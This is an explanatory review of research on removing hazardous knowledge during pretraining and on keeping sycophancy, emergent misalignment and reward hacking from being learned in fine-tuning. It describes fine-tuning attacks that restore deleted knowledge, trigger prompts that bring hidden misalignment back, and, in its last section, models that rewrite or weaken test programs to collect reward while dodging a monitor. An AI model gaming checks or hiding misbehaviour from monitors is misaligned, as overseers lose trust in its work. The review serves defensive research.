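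Masking activations also distorts the training of earlier layers, because they lose the gradient that should have reached them through the retain neurons. SGTM doesn't have this problem. The original method also masked only some layers, so forget data could freely update the others.

Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation by removing SGTM's protection from the second MLP matrix and the attention output matrix, the two that activation masking leaves exposed. The model then did slightly better on other subjects, but its trade-off between forgetting and retention was worse than with full SGTM. The original method ended training with about the same losses that a filtered model had reached after a fifth of its training.

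### Why unlabeled text trains the same weights

Cloud and colleagues suggest that an effect they call absorption mostly keeps unlabeled biology articles from teaching biology to the retain weights, even though these articles can update every weight. Labeled text first creates useful features in the forget weights. These features then help the model predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

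As an invented example, suppose the forget neurons have learned to recognize gene names. In an unlabeled article on genetics, they raise the probability of the right next token from 0.2 to 0.9. The gradient for that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, which falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the retain weights get a much smaller update from this token. The forget neurons are also strongly active on this text, and the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so their outgoing weights get a large share of the remaining update.

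Several experiments support this explanation. When Cloud and colleagues routed the learning for a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream, the entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. They also found that DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own expert network and uses only one expert at a time, failed to remove the forest stories when any labels were missing. This fits the explanation, because an expert that isn't used to predict an unlabeled story can't reduce the error on it.

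Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget data. With all masks turned off, Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the forget weights, relative to the size of the weights, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the retain weights. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish got into the retain weights. They suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

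They also measured how much got through. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out how much Spanish text produces a given loss. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the SGTM model knew about as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{0.965}{144} \approx 0.7\%.$$

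With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers with unusual vocabulary. Training on the labeled examples may not give the forget weights the features needed to absorb such text.

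### Relearning biology

On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. One dropped only articles labeled as biology, and the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each model's loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The last column shows how many biology tokens it took to fine-tune each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

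| | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on related subjects (%) | Penalty on general subjects (%) | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 6 | 92 million |

A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million tokens to relearn it. The SGTM model needed an amount equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, which contained about 137 million tokens of it. This is strong evidence that SGTM removed the knowledge, at least at this scale.

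The SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could make it slower to learn anything, so its slower relearning of biology isn't evidence that SGTM resists retraining better than filtering does. When Shilov and colleagues instead started from less-trained filtered models with the same general loss, the model with the biology filter took about as long as SGTM to relearn biology. SGTM's loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed.

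The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the saved compute was used to train the filtered models on more text about those subjects. SGTM uses compute to learn biology that it later deletes, and its penalty of 6% (5% in one of the paper's appendices) would be a lot of compute for a large model. But it removed more biology than the stricter filter did and kept more of the related subjects. Both filters left very little biology, so a developer with labels this good might reasonably choose filtering to save compute. In the bilingual experiments, SGTM's advantage in forgetting was clearest when the classifier missed a substantial share of the Spanish.

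### Modules for different users

A company may want to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. With SGTM, it could in principle give the laboratory the model from before deletion. But the standard version of SGTM learns biology so inefficiently that it has an 85% penalty on the subject even before deletion. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%.

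Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. They add several small MLPs to each layer beside the main one, with one module for each restricted subject. The output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

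When the model trains on virology, the main MLP and the virology module both help predict the text. The training program always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only with a set probability (50% in the main experiments). When the model trains on general text, the program sometimes also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are active. A provider can then serve the same model with any combination of modules, or delete the restricted ones before publishing the weights.

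Updating the shared weights half the time is a compromise, because it lets some virology knowledge into them, but training on some virology also improves them. In small models trained on children's stories, raising the probability of updating the shared weights from 0 to 1 improved performance on the topics to keep but made deletion less effective.

Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio. If $\ell$ is a model's loss on some subject, $\ell_0$ is the final loss of an ordinary model of the same size, and $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps the ordinary model took to reach loss $\ell$, then

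$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell)}{s(\ell_0)}.$$

A ratio of 0.7 means the model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 70% of its training. Even thorough removal can leave a ratio this high, because a model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and scientific writing. The target is therefore the ratio of a model trained on data with the subject filtered out.

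The next table gives the ratios for a 26-million-parameter model trained on stories with 48 topics, four of which were restricted. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign similar probabilities to all possible next tokens on forget data. The LoRA method trains a model on filtered data and then adds a separate adapter for each restricted topic. The attack consisted of 75 training steps on 128 short passages per topic.

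| | General topics | Restricted topics, kept | Restricted topics, removed | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are almost the same as those of filtering, and the attack brought back nearly everything that MaxEnt had suppressed.

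### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800-million-parameter models and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text.

GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. GRAM produced five configurations in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. The attacker fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes. This undid most of MaxEnt's effect, but models trained with GRAM, LoRA or filtering recovered much less of the removed knowledge.

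MaxEnt was the only unlearning method in the comparison. Roland and colleagues didn't test methods designed to resist retraining, such as CIR, which did much better than RMU in other experiments. Their attack also used only about one six-hundredth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

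The LoRA method did about as well as GRAM here and is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it when the labels are complete. Its adapters contain the restricted knowledge instead of suppressing it, so a developer who withholds them publishes a model that never trained on that knowledge. GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were active at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules active, while combining four LoRA adapters made performance worse on every subject.

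GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with all modules active. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96) than with filtering (0.99). This test is the best evidence for absorption on realistic subjects, but the labels were again missing at random. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the content of the data as an open question in a July 2026 summary.

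### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. As size increased, models trained with GRAM, LoRA or filtering fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects, but they stayed close to it on general text. Roland and colleagues think a small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which it can also learn from other text, and that more of a large model's progress depends on virology itself.

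Roland and colleagues point out, however, that larger models are still better than smaller ones at virology and the other removed subjects after the removal, and an attacker cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with an ordinary model of the same size. The apparent increase in resistance to attack can also be misleading, because the attack always used half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

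The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters a change in the training procedure made GRAM unusually good at the subject it kept. The general trend is still encouraging because it also appeared with filtering and LoRA. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it routes updates into adapters on an already pretrained model.

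### Filtering single tokens

A document on sports may contain two sentences about treating a knee injury, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related biology.

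One version of their method, loss masking, changes gradients rather than data. The model reads the complete text, but medical tokens don't count toward the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is token $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. Loss masking discards the updates from medical tokens, whereas gradient routing would send them to a few weights to be deleted later.

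The model can still learn some medicine this way. In "She took ibuprofen and the headache went away", the model isn't trained to predict "ibuprofen". But if "went away" counts toward the loss, the gradient for those words passes back through attention to the vector for "ibuprofen", so the model may learn what the drug does. The other version, token removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

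Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering hurt performance on biology less than document filtering did. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

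An attacker can fine-tune the finished model instead of training a new one, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need. In a test of such fine-tuning, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to match an unfiltered model. Loss masking needed 3 times as many and document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

That last figure is surprisingly low, given how well O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford's document filter probably left more of the subject in the data, since they set their main filters to balance missed text against needlessly removed text, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. The two studies also used different subjects and different measures of recovery. Filtering can therefore give very different levels of protection, and whether gradient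 routing matches it depends on which filter is used for comparison.

Token filtering also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that might be medical, but this lowers general performance. Gradient routing may have an advantage here, since absorption can make up for some missing labels, but none of these papers compares the two methods directly.

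Rathi and Radford found that token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

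### What deletion can't prevent

The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining. If the model later turns out to be good at some other dangerous task, there is no module to delete, and the developer has to use one of the less reliable methods for finished models. Adding many modules in advance might help. With 20 restricted story topics instead of four, GRAM still separated them, though deletion removed somewhat less.

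Some knowledge also belongs to both a dangerous subject and a useful one. Putting all of it in the deleted weights harms the useful subject, but putting it in the shared weights leaves part of the dangerous subject in the model. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science shows how large the harm to useful subjects can be.

None of the experiments with SGTM or GRAM tested whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task. The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions, and both papers rely mainly on loss. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, would affect the separation between modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, hadn't applied it to its production models as of July 2026.

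Models trained on filtered data can still use hazardous facts from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues largely prevented this by adding circuit breaking, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be just as vulnerable as filtering to text in the prompt.

Anyone who has the weights and enough text on the subject can also teach it to the model again. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make this harder by adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. The models seemed to relearn the real facts slightly more slowly, but the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous questions before any attack. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models better at guessing the answers.

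## Keeping a behavior from being learned during fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on math conversations in which a user proposes an answer and the assistant praises it, then works through the problem. The model learns to solve the problems, but because the user is always right in these conversations, it may also learn to agree with every user. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on data like this, and it became more likely to confirm wrong answers.

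Filtering can't help here, because every example teaches both the skill and the habit. Routing whole examples into separate weights has the same problem. Several newer methods keep the data and change the model's activations, prompt or adapters during training. A provider can apply them when a customer fine-tunes a model through its service, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who has the weights and can train without them.

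### What changes in training, and what the developer deploys

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of vector as run-time steering. But instead of subtracting the sycophancy vector from a finished model's activations, the developer adds it during fine-tuning,

$$h' = h + \varepsilon v,$$

and stops adding it once training ends. While the vector is there, the model is already sycophantic, so the weights need not learn sycophancy to fit the examples.

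Inoculation prompting keeps a model from learning a trait by changing the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction to each prompt that tells the model to show the trait, then drops the instruction after training. Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), and both groups' papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes something away instead. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, explain that the developer first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the main directions in which its activations changed. A person or another model reads texts that strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions that express the unwanted concept. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again while removing those directions from its activations:

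$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. This is directional ablation with several directions. The ablation also applies to the gradients, so training can't make the new weights use the removed directions. The finished model runs without the ablation.

Riché and colleagues' method uses two LoRA adapters. They train the first, the inoculation adapter, on examples of only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real task data. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

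| Method | During fine-tuning | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Add the trait's vector to the activations | New weights, no vector |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction to show the trait | New weights, ordinary prompt |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Remove the concept's directions from the activations | New weights, no ablation |
| Inoculation adapter | Attach a frozen adapter that produces the trait | Original weights with the task adapter only |

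### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Tan and colleagues first tested inoculation prompting on a pair of harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered in capitalized Spanish, even on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

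They then studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. An instruction that described the coding errors also reduced the effect, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

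Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. A model told to be evil already gives evil answers a fairly high probability, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. The instruction therefore has to bring out the trait before training. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training also protected better against the model learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions at all, so choosing a prompt by how strongly it brought out the trait didn't work.

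Small changes in wording can matter a lot. With the math conversations, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to show the bad behavior when a user asked for it.

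Developers have used the method on real products as well as in small experiments. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production training where the model had learned to cheat on its tasks.

### Why adding a trait can prevent learning it

Consider an invented model with only one relevant number, $a$, the component of its activation along the trait vector. The training data fit best when this component is 3, and the loss is

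$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + \varepsilon - 3)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of the vector that the developer adds. Gradient descent pushes $a$ in proportion to $3 - a - \varepsilon$. If $a$ starts at 0 and the developer adds nothing, the push is +3, so the model learns the trait. With $\varepsilon = 3$ there is no push. With $\varepsilon = 7$ the push is −4, and training lowers $a$ below its starting point. The developer then removes the vector, and the model has less of the trait than before training.

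Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for this change of sign in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main dataset had an assistant with an "evil" persona, which might answer a question about open-mindedness with advice on manipulating people. For each token they computed

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right),$$

where $-\partial L/\partial h$ is the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation and $v$ is the evil vector. A positive value means that training pushes toward the trait. The next table gives averages over the first 200 training examples, measured before any training, along with the average loss per token of the responses.

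| Added to the model | Cosine with evil vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Evil vector | −0.0214 | 3.968 |
| Evil prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 |

The cosines are small because activations have thousands of coordinates, but they follow the same pattern as in the invented model. The vector reversed the push toward the trait, and the prompts nearly removed that push.

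The losses differ too. Prompts lowered the loss, as Tan and colleagues' explanation predicts. The vector raised it, by about as much as a random vector of the same length, so its protection can't depend on making the data less surprising. The invented model behaves the same way, with a loss of 4.5 when $\varepsilon = 0$, 0 when $\varepsilon = 3$ and 8 when $\varepsilon = 7$. In a real model that adds the vector at every token $t$,

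$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\cdot v,$$

so the loss reaches a minimum where the total push along $v$ changes sign. In Qwen, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The main experiments used a strength of 2. Past the minimum, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and training pushes back.

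### How much the direction of the push explains

Grant and colleagues tested whether the sign of this push matters by changing the gradients directly, without adding anything to the activations. At every layer and token, they forced the part of the gradient along the evil vector to push toward the trait or away from it, or deleted that part. After training for one pass through the data, they had a language model score the results for evil from 0 to 100.

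| Gradient along the evil vector | Trained on evil data | Trained on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced toward the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Deleted | 89.6 | 0.0 |

Doing the same along a random direction had almost no effect, so the choice of direction can change what a model learns. These interventions were drastic, though. Forcing the gradient toward the trait cut the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing beyond one pass made the model collapse.

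Deleting the part of the gradient along the evil vector did almost nothing to protect the model. The model must be able to learn evil through other directions, just as a model can regain refusals without restoring the direction a developer removed. In another test, Grant and colleagues deleted the same part of the gradient while applying preventative steering. The evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90, so the reversed gradient along the evil vector accounts for only some of the protection that steering gives. Under inoculation prompting, the same deletion changed the score from 1.2 to 1.1, so the protection from prompting doesn't seem to depend on this part of the gradient.

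The content of the signal matters a great deal. If the model just learned to be evil when the vector or prompt was present, which is another possible explanation, any distinctive signal should work. But a random vector left 98% of the evil behavior in place, and random sentences in the prompt left 97%. Prompts that asked for sycophancy left 66% on average, with scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording. Context matters too, since most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the researchers tested defended models with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

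### Steering and prompting at equal cost

Both methods can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. To measure this, Grant and colleagues rewrote all the evil responses in capital letters. A defense that acts only on evil would still let the model learn to write in capitals. They weakened the prompting until the model learned at least half as much capitalization as it did without a defense, then chose the steering strength that brought capitalization closest to the level reached with prompting.

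| | Evil score (0–100) | Text in capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.9 | 99.4 |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8 |

The two methods perform about equally, and neither is very selective at these settings. Stronger versions of both removed nearly all the evil behavior but also kept the model from learning capitals.

The comparison uses an unusual form of inoculation prompting. To weaken the method, the researchers drew each prompt at random from a set of three, whereas most developers would use one fixed prompt. In a test with sycophancy, single prompts lowered the score from 94.1 to an average of 5.6, while the set of three lowered it only to 41.1. The researchers also included the prompt in the training loss, which made prompting block harmless traits more strongly. Tan and colleagues, who trained only on the responses, had kept much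 of the capitalization.

The methods differ much more when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model to be evil and then trained it further on the same kind of data. Its final evil score was 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than with no defense, but only 0.7 points lower with the set of three prompts. Single prompts did somewhat better. On a mildly evil model that started at 34.3, the final score was an average of 4.8 points lower with single prompts than with no defense, and 28.2 points lower with steering.

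This fits the measured gradients. If training no longer pushes the model toward a trait, the model won't learn more of it but will keep what it has. Reversing the push also removes some of the existing trait, which gives a developer who wants to undo earlier training a good reason to choose steering.

For a trait the model doesn't yet have, the choice is less clear. Steering reversed or strengthened the push away from the trait in all nine combinations of trait and model in the main comparison, but the size of the change in the gradient didn't predict how well steering worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 after steering and 0.9 after prompting. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering changed the gradient strongly but lowered a hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

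The cosine can still help a developer reject a bad vector before training. Measurements on the original Qwen model correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy during training but that the sycophancy vector wouldn't protect much against evil.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may still have learned the trait and linked it to similar prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and then tested it with other system prompts. Some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought out broadly misaligned answers. The same prompts didn't do this in the original model or in one fine-tuned on secure code.

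The clearest numbers come from a dataset that leads a model to identify as Hitler when a question has an unusual format. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to such questions. Seven of ten models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" gave that name at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0 to 90%, depending on the model. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

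Results depend on the instruction. A different instruction, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore don't treat either result as typical.

In these experiments, the researchers trained models on text written by other models or people. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from its own responses, which should already be fairly likely under the inoculation prompt. To approximate this, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written when told to lie. With the exact inoculation prompt restored, about 12% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's lies. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer brought out any misalignment. But Qwen3-32B didn't show the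 same benefit. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Simpler remedies can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% under the same coding prompt. A developer who checks only standard questions could miss this misalignment, so tests should include prompts that resemble the training data and the inoculation prompt.

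### Adapters instead of prompts

Riché and colleagues expected inoculation adapters to leave fewer such triggers, because the developer discards the adapter and a user can't bring it back with words. They tested three versions. The basic one applies the frozen adapter at full strength. In the gated version, the change that the adapter makes to an activation $x$ is

$$B\left(g(x) \odot Ax\right), \qquad g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

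where $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's frozen matrices, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to choose how strongly each of its components acts on each token. The complementary version also multiplies the components of the task adapter by $1 - g(x)$, so that one adapter is weak where the other is strong.

The experiments covered nine setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset combined an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, hate speech or emergent misalignment, with a wanted one, such as answering in French or citing academic sources. This is a harder test than one with only an unwanted trait, because a method that stops the model from learning anything would fail it.

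On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one better. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as preventative steering. Concept ablation fine-tuning and a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's both did worse on average than these adapters.

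The confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is, and results varied a lot between setups. However, the comparison didn't favor the adapters, since Riché and colleagues picked the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors for each of the four emergent misalignment setups, but trained only one inoculation adapter per setup. Their version of concept ablation also derived its directions from the inoculation adapter, so the original method might perform differently.

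Adapters had a clearer advantage for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one setup, the training answers were French text in a letter-shifting cipher. The original model couldn't write in this cipher when asked, so inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. Models trained with an inoculation adapter learned to answer in French, though all the French in their training data was enciphered, and did not reliably learn the cipher. In two other setups, a prompt couldn't bring out the trait because one model refused to write hate speech and the other followed instructions poorly. The adapters worked at least partly in all three setups, and preventative steering worked in two.

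Riché and colleagues also searched for prompts that bring the trait back. In three setups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the trait again after prompts that negated the original instruction (such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the subject of the training data. Riché and colleagues found no such triggers for the basic adapter, a few weak ones for the gated version and several visible ones for the complementary version. An automated search found none for the basic or gated version, though they call this weak evidence. Prompts that openly asked for the bad behavior could still produce it after every method.

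The developer has to train an adapter that produces the unwanted trait, but the training examples don't have to resemble the task data, which may reduce the work. Adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as ones trained on matching questions.

### Steering against hallucination can change refusals

Like run-time steering, preventative steering can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the models showed the trait they were taught at rates of 89 to 100%. The table shows how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded at strengths of 0 and 3, and how much of the trait remained at 3.

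| | Hallucination data: attack success (%) | Hallucination left (%) | Sycophancy data: attack success (%) | Sycophancy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of steering strengths. The change in refusals was welcome in this case, but it may mostly have undone damage from the training data, since the unsteered results show that fine-tuning on hallucinations made the models much easier to attack. One possible reason is that the data taught the models to answer everything, and the hallucination vector already produced this tendency during training, so the weights learned less of it.

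Even this improvement didn't appear on every test. The two Qwen models still complied with about 25 to 43% of unsafe requests from XSTest at the higher strengths. For sycophancy, the benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether steering had made each model safer. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended at its starting level, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59%.

Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small changes for sycophancy may be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points for hallucination are much less likely to be noise, especially since they appeared in all three models. A strength of 3 may have been too low to prevent the traits themselves. Riché and colleagues tried strengths of 1 and 5 in their own setups and found that 5 worked better.

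### Routing reward hacking into a removable adapter

In reinforcement learning, the unwanted behavior often comes from the reward. A model can get a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by rewriting the test meant to check its program. This is called reward hacking. A monitor can look for hacks and lower the reward when it finds one, but the model may then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses.

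*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduces gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which uses the monitor without changing the reward. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each MLP, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. During training, the model writes responses with both adapters active. If the monitor flags a response, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

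The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would in effect change the reward.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles that required combining given integers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the program that tested it, and received the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by making the test accept anything, by deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

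With a reward penalty, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor could detect and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses, so a developer with this monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of responses while both adapters were active, nearly always in the detectable way. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version where cheating was impossible. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of responses, so the low rate depended on the routing.

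Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and models trained with either method solved fewer puzzles than models trained with GRAFT. The researchers tried several inoculation prompts, but they tuned the learning rate for GRAFT and not for inoculation prompting. When only half the puzzles were open to cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and puzzles solved. GRAFT's advantage may therefore be largest when a model has few chances to earn its reward honestly.

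GRAFT also trains the model part of the time in an "anchor environment", where only the retain adapter is active and the model works on tasks that it can't hack. Without these anchor steps, the retain adapter would never work alone before deployment. In the number-puzzle experiment, the anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems from LeetCode. Leaving out the anchor steps made no significant difference in that experiment, but it did in smaller ones.

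Those experiments used a 135-million-parameter model and six toy tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned an undeserved bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", so a penalty for flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method and still performed better than the original model. Without anchor steps, performance fell to near zero on two tasks and below the original model's on a third. The anchor steps used the same tasks as the rest of training, with a penalty for flagged hacks, so a developer may not need a separate environment free of hacks.

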